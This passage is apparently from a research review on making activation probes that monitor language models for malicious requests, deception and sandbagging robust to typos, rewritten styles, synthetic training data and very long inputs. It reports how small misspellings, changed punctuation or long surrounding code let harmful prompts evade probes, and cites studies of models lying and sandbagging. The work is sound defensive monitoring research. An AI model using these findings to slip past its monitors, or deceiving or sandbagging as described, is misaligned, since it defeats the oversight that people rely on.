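| Final full stop added or removed | Yes | Yes |
| Final punctuation replaced | Question mark to full stop or slash; full stop to slash | Question mark to full stop |

Training messages received random combinations of edits, while each test message received every applicable edit from the test list. With this training, the detection rate rose from 85.4% to 93.8% on the edited test messages and from 97.4% to 97.5% on clean messages.

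The original probe is a good matched control because the recipe altered the training messages instead of adding copies, so both probes trained on the same number of examples. The retrained probe's result on clean messages is a little surprising, because it trained only on altered ones. Rusak and colleagues kept half of each training batch clean when they added noise to images, but that precaution seems unnecessary with edits this small.

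The retrained probe still missed 6.2% of the misspelled malicious prompts, compared with 2.5% of the clean ones. Unfamiliar combinations of errors can't fully explain this gap, because one of the training edits, replacing a final full stop with a slash, lowered the detection rate to 93.8% on its own, the same rate as for the whole set of test errors. The other single edits gave rates between 95.5% and 98.0%. Training on an edit therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will be robust to it, probably because some of the directions that the edit changes also carry information about intent.

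This is mostly a success at the first of the three steps of generalization described earlier, because the test datasets and nearly all the edits were familiar.

### Reading more tokens

A developer can have the probe read more of the message instead of changing the training text. David and colleagues compared five probes, all trained on clean text. They tested them on the errors near the end of the message and on much heavier typing noise, with a neighbouring-key typo in every second word. Two of the probes use attention and maximum pooling, which Kramár and colleagues had tried in probes for Gemini. The table shows the change in the detection rate at 1% false alarms, in percentage points.

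| Probe | A few errors near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, mean of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Neural network, mean of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Neural network, attention over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Neural network, maximum over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens almost eliminates the damage from a few typos, just as it dilutes the signal from a few suspicious tokens in a long input. If typos change the scores of three tokens in a 100-token message, the mean score changes by only 3% of the average change in those three scores.

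When every second word had a typo, the neural network that averages all tokens went from the best of the five probes to the worst. David and colleagues say this is because attention and maximum pooling can favour the tokens that typos have not disturbed, while a plain average cannot.

That may be only part of the explanation. The linear probe also takes a plain average, over 16 tokens that are just as full of typos, and lost only 4.5 points. The neural network transforms each token's activation before averaging and learned this transformation from clean text, so it may respond badly to misspelled tokens. Testing a linear probe that averages the whole message would help separate the two explanations.

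The last-token probe did better when the typing noise misspelled every second word than when there were only a few errors, probably because of where the errors fell. The lighter test deliberately alters the last word and the final punctuation, whereas the heavier one leaves the punctuation alone and often leaves the last word unchanged too.

Labels for the user's intent mostly stay valid even when the text is heavily misspelled. In the comparison by Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier, the models understood the same intent in 84% to 98% of heavily misspelled cases, depending on the model and the type of prompt, but their responses were equivalent in only 50% to 76%. The retraining recipe altered only the ends of messages, so nobody has reported the effect of training on heavily misspelled text.

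### Reading after a fixed suffix

The most effective remedy in *Latent Undertow* is to read the activation later. David and colleagues add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and train the probe on the activation at the text's last token. By then, the model has processed about 30 correctly spelled tokens since the user's last typo. The activation still contains information about the message because each token's activation depends on the tokens before it.

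The added text doesn't affect the reply. The system processes the message once and stores the intermediate results in a KV cache, so it can run the added tokens without processing the message again. It reads the activation, then discards the added tokens before the model starts to answer. This took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for batches of 32.

| Probe | Clean messages | Messages with typing errors |
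|---|---|---|
| Last token of the message, clean training | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Last token of the message, training on typing errors | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Last token of the suffix, clean training | 99.3% | 98.7% |

With the suffix, the probe missed 1.35% of misspelled malicious prompts, compared with 6.2% after retraining on typing errors.

The earlier formula for a linear probe helps explain the difference. A typo that moves the activation by δ changes the score by w·δ. Retraining leaves δ unchanged and adjusts w to be less sensitive to it. When δ is large and varied, the probe has to put less weight on many directions, including some useful ones. Moving the readout to the suffix makes δ smaller, so the probe can keep using those directions. If the turn shrinks to 15% of its original size, from 50° to 7.5°, the activation moves 0.13R instead of 0.85R. Unlike adding the suffix, retraining also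 requires a developer to guess which errors users will make.

The suffix protects against typos and also raised detection on clean messages. This may be because the probe now always reads the same word in the same context, which leaves less irrelevant variation in its input. The turn caused by typing errors was about half as large when David and colleagues put the suffix in a separate system message instead of the user's message.

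The comparison favours the suffix in one respect, because nearly all the test errors were close to the end of the message, where moving the readout should help most. If every second word had a typo, the suffix would still follow a badly damaged message, and David and colleagues report no result for that case. They suggest combining the suffix, pooling and training on typing errors, but have not tested this.

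### Kinds of error that were not in the training data

A probe trained on one kind of typing error will be more useful if it also resists others, and there is some evidence that different errors affect activations in a similar way. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether a Korean question contained a typo. Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, and the study covered four kinds of error within a block, such as a missing or repeated letter. Lee and Lee trained each probe on three kinds and tested it on the fourth, with test questions from a different dataset. Across four models, the average AUROC was between 0.905 and 0.943.

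The four kinds of error must therefore move activations partly in a common direction. A probe for malicious intent trained on some of them could learn to give that direction little weight, which would protect it from the others too. How well this would work depends on how much of the change in activations lies in the common direction, and a typo detector's AUROC doesn't measure that. The result may not extend to every typing error. Lee and Lee left missing spaces out of this test because missing spaces had a much weaker effect on the activations.

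Single-letter errors and whole-word changes seem to be less alike. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) traces the difference to how models split text into tokens. Deleting a word removes its tokens and usually leaves the others unchanged, while mistyping a letter may cause the word to be split into quite different tokens. In the paper's measurements, one wrong character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while one deleted word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

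They then trained two versions of BERT to represent the meaning of sentences. For one version, half of the training pairs matched a clean sentence with a copy containing random character errors. They tested both versions with 10% of characters replaced at random, which leaves an error in about 41% of five-letter words. The ordinary version kept 52% of its clean performance, while the version trained on errors kept 59% but did slightly worse on clean text. This training helped only with character errors. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard errors protected against character errors just as well and kept the model robust to missing words.

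Tao and colleagues changed the model's weights, so training a probe on typos without changing the model may help less. Haller and colleagues' truth probes, for example, lost AUROC even after training on misspelled statements. The BERT result is a reason to mix several kinds of noise in training if a probe needs to resist them all, but nobody appears to have tested such a mixture on a probe for malicious intent.

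### New datasets

David and colleagues also ran leave-one-dataset-out tests, but only on probes trained on clean text. They report no result for the typo-trained probe on a dataset left out of its training. They expect retraining to recover a smaller share of the lost detection when the dataset changes. Fomin's experiments don't test this, because none of his seven remedies altered the text of the prompts.

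The tests they did run show how much larger a problem new datasets are. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate, averaged over the seven left-out datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts.

| Probe, trained on clean text | Clean | A few errors near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 38.9% | 35.4% | 33.6% |
| Linear, mean of the last 16 tokens | 44.3% | 43.4% | 40.2% |
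| Neural network, mean of all tokens | 40.6% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Neural network, attention | 46.3% | 47.7% | 43.8% |
| Neural network, maximum | 44.3% | 43.4% | 38.1% |
| Linear, last token of the suffix | 47.2% | 42.7% | Not reported |

A few typing errors lowered the last-token probe's detection rate on new datasets by 3.5 points. Even if training on typing errors reversed this drop, the rate would only return to 38.9%, far below the 97.4% on familiar datasets (though those contained a different mixture of prompts). To help with transfer, the training would have to improve detection on clean prompts from new datasets.

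The average drop of 3.5 points also understates how much typos can weaken the probe. On two of the seven datasets, the probe caught less than 3% of malicious prompts even without typos, so its detection rate could barely fall. On the two where it worked best, typos reduced detection from 93.5% to 85.4% and from 82.4% to 71.2%.

The suffix results show that robustness to typos on familiar datasets does not necessarily carry over to new ones. The suffix reduced the loss from typing errors from 12 points to 0.6 on familiar datasets, but on new datasets the loss was 4.5 points, slightly more than without the suffix. This may be partly because the suffix probe detected more prompts before the errors were added, which left more room for a drop. It still caught more misspelled prompts than the ordinary probe caught clean ones.

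The suffix's benefit on clean prompts from new datasets is also unreliable. In their follow-up, David and Fomin tried several suffixes on a different selection of datasets, again leaving out one dataset at a time. The table shows the percentage-point change in detection rate at 1% false alarms, compared with no suffix.

| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request to read the message carefully | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
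| A request to classify it as A or B | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| A request to classify it as malicious or benign | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

A neutral suffix raised detection on Llama by about 8 points in one experiment and lowered it by 9 in the other. The experiments used different datasets, and the follow-up compared every malicious set with one shared pool of harmless prompts. These differences may explain some of the disagreement. Naming the two classes raised average detection on all three models. David and Fomin caution that detection rates at such a strict threshold vary a lot, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain. They did not test misspelled prompts.

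Training on typing errors could plausibly improve transfer by making the probe less reliant on final punctuation. The last token of a message is often a punctuation mark, and changing the mark changes the activation there considerably. If malicious prompts in some training datasets usually lack a final full stop and harmless ones usually have one, the probe can use the full stop as a spurious cue. The retraining recipe adds or removes the final full stop in 8/15 of messages (53%, which is above half because at least one edit is always applied). After that, the presence of a final full stop is almost no guide to how the original message ended, so the probe has little reason to use it.

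This would help only if malicious and harmless prompts in the training datasets have different endings, which a developer could check by counting the endings in each group. Differences in subject, length and format would remain, and the probe could still use them.

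## Training on paraphrases and changed writing styles

Typing errors leave most of a text's wording, tone and sentence structure unchanged, so a probe can still use any of these as a cue. Paraphrasing a text or changing its style can alter all three. This might keep the probe from relying on confounders that typos leave in place, but a rewrite is also more likely than a typo to make the label wrong. The best evidence for the approach comes from deception probes that were trained on four writing styles and then worked almost perfectly on four others. In the same study, though, probes did not transfer from one kind of deception to another.

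### Eight writing styles

Kumar's study, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, covers four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. For the main dataset, Kumar used a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) to have the model answer factual questions either honestly or with deliberate falsehoods. Kumar then trained a logistic regression probe on the activation at the last token of each reply and picked the best layer for each model. On neutral text, the probes distinguished honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly for every model.

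Kumar then tested the probes on eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. For the 4B and 27B models, Kumar also trained new probes on the neutral data plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four.

| Training data | Test data | Mean AUROC, 4B | Mean AUROC, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | All eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
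| Neutral and four styles | The same four styles | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Neutral and four styles | The other four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The last row matches Kumar's abstract. The first two rows come from a machine-written summary of the paper, so the size of the improvement is less certain than the final scores. The abstract confirms that the neutral probes collapsed when the style changed and that the larger model did worse. The first row is also an average across twice as many styles as the last, so the difference between them doesn't measure the gain exactly.

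Even so, the last row shows that the activations contained a usable signal in styles the probe was not trained on. The neutral probe had relied on features that did not carry over when the style changed. Kumar therefore blames narrow training data for the failure, and also for the larger model's greater fragility, since both models recovered.

Resetting the threshold for each style would probably not have fixed the neutral probe. If a style shifted every activation by the same amount δ, it would change every score by w·δ and leave their ranking unchanged. Assuming each AUROC compares honest and deceptive replies in the same style, a fall to chance means that the style affected the two classes differently, or that its effect varied enough between replies to obscure the difference between the classes.

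This is a clear success at the second of the three steps of generalization, but it's less clear how far it extends. Some of the eight styles resemble each other, such as Shakespearean and poetic, so training on one may have made the other easy to classify. An average over four styles can also hide a poor result on one of them. All the models come from one family, and nobody has reported whether the same training works on Llama or Qwen.

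### One direction or several

To find out why the probes were fragile, Kumar tested whether the deception signal lies along one direction in the activations or is spread over several. Kumar trained a linear classifier on only the top k principal components. The table shows its AUROC on neutral text.

| Components kept | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
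| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

Kumar's table shows that the direction a linear probe uses to detect deception has to combine several components and is not the one along which the data vary most. This does not support Kumar's broader conclusion that deception is not a single linear direction, because a linear probe on 50 components still scores each activation as w·x + b, which uses one direction. In a separate test against a statistical baseline, Kumar found no set of components that formed a significant "deception subspace", even though five or more together were enough to detect deception.

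A probe can separate two classes well by combining many weak features. Suppose its features are independent, each normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, and each gives an AUROC of 0.65 alone. Ten of them together give 0.89, and fifty give 0.997. If a new style made ten of the fifty uninformative, a probe that used only the other forty would still have an AUROC of 0.993.

This plausibly explains why the restyled examples helped. On neutral data, many combinations of features separate the classes almost perfectly, and ordinary training doesn't penalize those that a change of style disrupts. Restyled examples make the disrupted features less useful, so training shifts weight to others. Retraining couldn't have helped if there had been only one informative feature and the new styles had disrupted it.

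Kumar also ruled out that the probes were merely detecting the model's uncertainty about its next token. The correlation between the probes' scores and this uncertainty was never stronger than 0.454, and removing the part of the scores related to it changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

### Transfer between kinds of deception

Of Kumar's two other datasets, one used role-playing scenarios to induce deception, and the other came from MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Before running the experiments, Kumar decided that a single deception direction should transfer between datasets with an AUROC of at least 0.90. The probes failed this test, with a lowest AUROC of 0.147.

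One possible reason was that different kinds of deception are easiest to detect at different layers. To check, Kumar compared three versions of the probe on the 12B and 27B models:

1. The original probe, at the layer that worked best for its own training data.
2. The same weights, applied at the layer that worked best for the new data.
3. A new probe, trained on the original data at that second layer.

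Changing the layer and retraining lowered the AUROC overall, by 0.048 on the 12B model and 0.028 on the 27B model. Gaps of 0.336 and 0.425 remained. Kumar describes the failure as geometric, meaning that different kinds of deception lie along different directions.

The comparison rules out the choice of layer as the explanation, but not confounders. A probe may point the wrong way because two kinds of deception differ, or because it learned something specific to its own dataset. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* gives some reason to suspect the second, since some directions supported by its roleplay data transferred much better than those ordinary training found.

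Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, had similar trouble in a lie-detection contest in July 2026. They later ran five of their linear probes on deception datasets that covered factual lies, secret keeping, sandbagging and concealment by agents. Each probe did very well on some datasets but ranked deceptive examples significantly below honest ones on at least one dataset unlike its training data. The researchers think the probes detect real signals whose connection with lying changes between settings.

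Restyling the training data doesn't obviously address this, because rewriting a false statement about geography in pirate speech doesn't change what it claims. Neither Kumar's abstract nor the summary mentions testing the style-trained probes on role-playing or MASK. That test would show whether making probes robust to style also makes them any more robust to new kinds of deception.

### Whether the probe reads the prompt

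The style result is also weaker evidence about deception than it appears, because a system prompt told the model whether to lie, and the probe may have learned to recognise that instruction. According to the summary of the paper, 29% to 41% of the replies labelled deceptive in the main dataset may not have been deceptive, because the model sometimes answered correctly after being told to lie.

These replies make it possible to check what the probe was detecting. Suppose that it responded only to false answers. It would then be unable to tell a correct answer given under the lying instruction from a correct answer given under the honest one. If a fraction f of the "deceptive" replies are in fact correct, the highest possible AUROC is

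(1 − f) + f/2 = 1 − f/2

This AUROC is 0.855 when f is 29% and 0.795 when f is 41%. The actual AUROC was at least 0.998, so the probe must respond to something present even when the model answers correctly. That could be the instruction itself or a failed attempt to lie.

The experiment therefore shows that a probe can learn to recognise a model under instructions to lie, whatever the writing style, but a model that deceives on its own initiative has no such instruction in its prompt. The instructions also strongly affect how well such probes work, and explained 70.6% of the variance in performance in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026).

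One way to separate lying from the instruction to lie is to give both classes the same instruction. EleutherAI's researchers did this for the only linear probe in their final contest entry, comparing cases where a model told to lie did so with cases where it stayed honest. Kumar's dataset seems to contain enough replies of both kinds for the same comparison. If style training still worked on this comparison, the result would be much better evidence that the method helps detect lies.

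### Rewording and translation

Most users don't write like pirates, so ordinary paraphrases are a more realistic test. There is much less evidence on training probes with them.

The strongest sign of a problem comes from *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, where an honesty direction failed on reworded questions. The experiment tested three kinds of rewording: synonym replacement, changes to sentence structure, and back-translation (translating a question into another language and back). All three reduced the direction's performance by about the same amount.

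However, probes from the same experiment scored at least 0.99 on MMLU exam questions for four of the five models. A probe that depended on the exact wording of its training questions should have failed on those too, so something else about the paraphrase test may have caused the collapse. The probes also had the unusual task of telling apart two fine-tuned copies of a model, one trained on correct answers and the other on incorrect ones. Their failure is therefore weak evidence of how paraphrasing would affect a probe that monitors a single model.

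*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports a better-controlled experiment on models that operate robots from written instructions. Rewording the instructions lowered the success rate of a matched control model, trained without paraphrases, by 32 percentage points. Rewording had no clear effect on the model trained with paraphrases, and its success rate on phrasings left out of training was 27.2 points higher than the control's. This training changed the model itself rather than a probe on its activations, so the same approach might help a probe less.

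*The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) provides some evidence that variety of style matters more than variety of topic for classifiers that learn to identify users' intents from synthetic text. The suggested reason is that varied styles stop a classifier from associating a style with a class. The study also found that asking for a style while generating the text worked better than changing it afterwards.

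If that holds for deception probes, a developer should ask the monitored model to reply in different styles instead of having a second model rewrite its replies. This also keeps the data on-policy.

Translation replaces almost every word, so it changes the surface of a text more than paraphrasing does. But it may also weaken the signal, since Haller and colleagues' truth probes did worse on translated statements even after training on them. Back-translation may be safer for a monitor of English text, because it returns the text to English. No published experiment appears to have trained a probe on translated text and measured its transfer to new datasets against a matched control.

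### New examples written by a language model

A language model can also write new training examples instead of rewording old ones. This augments the data without degrading it, but it carries a similar risk, because the probe may learn to recognise the model that wrote the examples.

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this on spam detection, starting with only one to ten real spam emails. They gave all of these emails to GPT-4o-mini and asked for realistic new ones that were more than simple variations. GPT-4o-mini wrote at most five at a time, and their program rejected any batch that contained a duplicate. They then trained 13 kinds of probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations, using ten random selections of emails.

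In the paper, tripling the number of spam examples worked best on average across all 13 kinds of probe, but doubling it worked best across the top five. This twofold expansion raised the average AUROC of those five by 0.026 and their detection rate at 1% false alarms by 10.4 percentage points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real spam emails. Doubling is therefore the better starting point for a developer who already knows which probes work well.

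Expanding the set to ten or twenty times its original size made performance worse on average, especially when there were very few real examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the probes began to overfit to GPT-4o-mini's style. They also read some of the generated emails and found that many were very similar.

The design makes this kind of overfitting easy. GPT-4o-mini wrote only spam, and every harmless email was real, so GPT-4o-mini's style was a sign of spam. Doubling the spam set made half of it synthetic, and the share rose to 90% with a tenfold expansion and 95% with a twentyfold one. Having GPT-4o-mini write the same share of the harmless emails would break this link, but Tyagi and Heimersheim did not try it.

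The effect also depended on the kind of probe. Linear probes improved moderately, but the gains tapered off at the largest expansions. Probes that compare an activation with the average of each class got much worse as the number of synthetic examples grew, perhaps because similar examples shift the average towards them. Probes based on sparse autoencoders kept improving even when the training set was twenty times its original size.

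The researchers tested the email probes on spam text messages to measure transfer. Expanding the training set to three to five times its original size tended to improve performance, while larger expansions did not consistently help and sometimes hurt. This is evidence of a benefit at the third step of generalization, although moving from spam emails to spam texts is a much smaller change than moving between kinds of deception. The researchers tried synthetic examples only for spam, so they have no matching result for their honesty probes.

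They also tested whether adding real harmless emails, without synthetic spam, improves transfer to text messages. With one to ten spam examples, adding the emails raised the AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the detection rate by 3.1 points. With 50 to 150 examples, it lowered both.

### When a rewrite makes the label wrong

Whether a label survives rewriting depends on what it describes.

| What the label describes | Example | What to do after rewriting |
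|---|---|---|
| The text | The user asks for help with a cyberattack | Check that the meaning is the same |
| The instruction | The system prompt tells the model to lie | Check that the instruction is still there |
| The model's behaviour | The model lies in its reply | Run the model again and label the new reply |

The last case causes the most trouble, because a model can respond differently to two prompts that mean the same thing. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, found that rewording a prompt changes deceptive answers much more often than honest ones. They had models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families choose between an honest option and a deceptive one in dilemmas where honesty meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would mean losing a raise.

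The researchers then changed the wording, the punctuation and the order of the two options, and measured how often the model's choice flipped. Honest choices rarely flipped, but a substantial share of the deceptive ones became honest. They found the same asymmetry when they kept the prompt unchanged and had the model reason again from the start.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to deceptive answers occupying smaller and less stable regions of the model's activations. Some asymmetry would appear even without this, because the models chose honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately. If every answer were an independent draw with an 80% chance of being honest, 80% of deceptive answers would flip on a second draw, compared with 20% of honest ones.

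The flip rates also overstate the effect of rewording alone, because the models tended to favour whichever option came last and the paraphrases sometimes swapped the order. The models were recommending deception to someone else rather than deceiving a user themselves, and the two behaviours may not be equally stable. Even with these caveats, it isn't safe to keep the old labels after paraphrasing.

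Suppose a developer rewrites 1,000 prompts, 200 of which originally produced deceptive replies. After the rewording, 80 of those 200 prompts (40%) produce honest replies, and 40 of the other 800 (5%) produce deceptive ones. If the developer keeps the old labels, 40% of the examples labelled deceptive will be wrong. Relabelling fixes this but leaves only 160 deceptive examples, so the developer may have to start with more prompts.

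These errors could do more harm than the random label flips discussed earlier, which leave the direction of a linear discriminant unchanged. Rewording probably flips decisions most often when they are close, so the wrong labels would cluster in particular kinds of prompt and could change what the probe learns.

Adding noise to stored activations avoids the problem, because the model has already written its reply. But when Yuan and colleagues added noise to the activations while the models were reasoning, deceptive choices again flipped more often than honest ones.

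### How to build a rewritten training set

For a probe that detects deception, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Rewrite the prompts for honest and deceptive examples in the same way and in the same proportions, so that signs of rewriting don't reveal the label.
2. Check that each rewrite keeps the meaning of the original, including names, numbers, negations and any answer options.
3. Run the monitored model on the rewritten prompt and store the activations from its new reply.
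4. Label the new reply. If a lie means contradicting what the model normally says, reword the neutral question as well and ask it again.
5. Repeat with several rewriters, and keep the work of one of them for testing.

Rerunning some of the original prompts too would show how many labels change by chance, without any rewording.

Existing methods can check whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses Qwen3-8B to compare the representations of survey questions and their paraphrases. It then replaces words with synonyms and keeps only versions whose similarity to the paraphrase is at least 0.80. It also uses Qwen3-8B to confirm that the original answer options still fit the question, since a paraphrase can be similar in meaning and still not match them. *Say It Another Way* (2026) adds checks that the paraphrase is realistic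 and that the rewriter made the requested change.

A similarity score isn't enough on its own to show that a paraphrase kept the original meaning. Adding "not" to a long sentence may barely change the score, but it reverses the truth of the statement. A second model that checks the paraphrase against the original for changed facts should catch more of these errors, and a person can check a sample.

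Using several rewriters is a sensible precaution, but it may not always help. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on conversations written by four language models. Combining the four sources improved probes for high-stakes situations, made no difference to probes for harmful replies, and worsened probes for instruction-following. The models wrote whole conversations instead of rewriting existing ones, so the results may not apply exactly to rewriting.

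Rewriting both classes in the same way probably matters more than the number of rewriters. If a single rewriter handles every example, its general style appears equally often with each label, so the probe can't use it to tell the classes apart. But the rewriter may still change the two classes differently, for example by making requests to deceive sound more polite. Different rewriters are less likely to introduce the same difference, so a sharp drop in the probe's performance on text from the rewriter kept for testing would suggest that the probe had learned one.

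## Training on shortened text and the shift to long inputs

Shortening a text removes content that rewriting would mostly keep. Researchers use "truncation" for three very different practices.

| Practice | What it could teach a probe | How it can delete the evidence for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting a transcript short | To detect the property early, and to ignore length if both classes end up equally long | The harmful or deceptive passage comes after the cut |
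| Leaving chosen tokens out of training | To ignore whatever those tokens reveal | The label depends on those tokens |
| Training only on short inputs to save money | Nothing; the aim is to save computation | The evidence survives, but the probe gets no practice with thousands of harmless tokens around it |

The strongest evidence, from Google's probes for Gemini, is against shortening training text. A probe that was trained only on short prompts and averaged its scores over every token missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts.

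### Leaving out the end of a statement

*Representation Engineering* (2023) supplied the pairs of honest and dishonest instructions that many deception probes still use. Natarajan and colleagues, who train probes in this style, drop the last five tokens of every statement to keep the probe from detecting whether the statement is true.

A truth probe needs the opposite treatment. Von Klinski and colleagues started with an existing probe that read the last token of each statement. It performed close to chance on models playing characters who assert falsehoods. It did much better when they moved the readout one token later, to the marker that ends the model's turn.

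The closest thing to a direct test of token dropping is an experiment by Natarajan and colleagues, who trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. Each probe used the first five tokens, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, or only the chat template tokens. This choice of tokens explained 0.6% of the variance in AUROC on other deception datasets for Gemma 2 9B and 0.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. For Gemma, the typical effect of token choice was therefore about 8% as large as the overall spread in AUROC (the square root of 0.006 is 0.077), and the typical effect of instruction choice was about eleven times larger.

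None of the five options kept the whole statement, so the experiment doesn't show what effect dropping the last five tokens has. It also measures only an average effect. If a choice of tokens helped under some instructions and hurt under others, most of that variation would be in the 23.6% of variance that the four factors didn't explain.

### Averaging the whole answer or only its end

A follow-up to the 2026 replication described earlier shows how much the choice of tokens can matter in another setting. In the replication, probes trained on roleplaying ranked sandbagging answers backwards. Its author suspected that averaging over the whole response had made the probes sensitive to format, and tested this by replacing each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence stating only the chosen answer.

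The author first used two models to design the test and choose a four-token window, then fixed the plan and ran it on a third model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The author trained a separate probe for each way of averaging, using the same 287 roleplaying examples. The table gives the probes' AUROC on 912 sandbagging responses.

| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
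| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit raised AUROC under one pooling rule and lowered it under the other. The two changes differed by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The author later found that the code had mistakenly split some training replies in two and treated the second part as a new message. After this was corrected, the changes were +0.201 and −0.194, nearly the same as before.

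The template deletes the model's reasoning, which the original labelling had relied on, so a response labelled deceptive may no longer contain anything deceptive. Removing that text produced the gain of 0.207 by moving the ranking closer to chance, but the gain is not useful because both probes still ranked the shortened responses the wrong way round.

The pooling rule mattered more than the template. On the original responses, using only the last four tokens raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.577. This comparison changes the tokens in training and testing together, so it can't separate the benefit of training on fewer tokens from that of testing on fewer. The result may also be specific to Llama, since the template barely changed the whole-response AUROC on Gemma 2 9B in the early tests. The author also found that a question's source dataset alone predicted its label with an AUROC of 0.946,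 so the probes may have picked up on the source.

### How a long input hides a short harmful passage

The earlier example of dilution covered only mean pooling. To compare mean pooling with the other methods, suppose one token in a prompt scores 20, every other token scores −1, and the monitor flags any prompt with a pooled score above 0. For attention pooling, suppose also that the token that scores 20 gets an attention score 5 higher than the others, so its weight is e⁵ (about 148) times that of any other token.

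| Pooling | 10 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1 | −0.998 |
| Attention | 18.8 | −0.69 |
| Maximum | 20 | 20 |
| Highest mean of any ten consecutive tokens | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Highest attention-weighted mean of any ten consecutive tokens | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Attention delays the dilution but doesn't prevent it. In the short prompt, the strong token gets 148/(148 + 9), or 94%, of the total weight. In the long one, it gets 148/(148 + 9,999), or 1.5%. To keep 94%, its attention score would have to be 12 higher than the others instead of 5. Training only on short prompts puts little pressure on a probe to learn such a large gap, because a gap of 5 already works on those prompts.

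Maximum pooling has the opposite weakness, since every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance of a harmless prompt setting off the monitor would be 0.01% at 10 tokens, 9.5% at 10,000 tokens and almost 100% at a million. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real increase would be slower. A rolling window is a compromise that averages a stray high score with its neighbours without letting the rest of the prompt dilute a cluster of high scores.

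Changing the pooling may not be enough if the monitored model attends less to the harmful passage in a long input. *LongGuard* (2026) examines language models that act as safety filters and finds that the token where they classify the input attends less to an unsafe passage as the harmless text around it grows. When the unsafe passage was repeated to prevent this dilution, attention to it was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so length alone does not explain the drop. If the same happens in a monitored model, the activation at the end of a long prompt would contain less information about the harmful part, and a probe that reads only the last token would be affected most.

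### Short training prompts and million-token tests

Kramár and colleagues tested these pooling methods on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training attacks were shorter than 10,000 tokens. For the long tests, they placed a request before, after or among the contents of several code repositories. The harmless versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They discarded any long attack whose request also appeared in the short training data, which left 436 of 2,147.

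Each probe read activations from the middle layer. The researchers trained 100 copies of each design from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also chose the threshold on validation data, which contained no long prompts, and gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. The last column of the table shows the weighted error over all nine test sets, including the short ones.

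| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention in training, maximum in testing | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
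| Best design from an automated search | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The results match the arithmetic closely. The mean and attention probes missed only 14% and 10% of short attacks, so they had learned to recognise harmful requests, but they failed to detect them when they were surrounded by code. The paper says that the attention probe flags too many long prompts, but its results show that the probe flagged no harmless ones and missed most of the attacks. Maximum pooling caught nearly all the attacks but raised many more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues' version, MultiMax, takes the highest score from each of several learned scoring rules, known as heads, and adds these scores together. With 20 heads, the false-alarm rate on long harmless prompts reached 82%.

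The rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average in each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. It kept both kinds of error on long prompts at 3% or less. Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments. They could not say which of their best designs is better, because the rolling-window probe beat the one from the automated search only 51% of the time when they simulated repeating the whole selection. Both reliably beat the linear probes.

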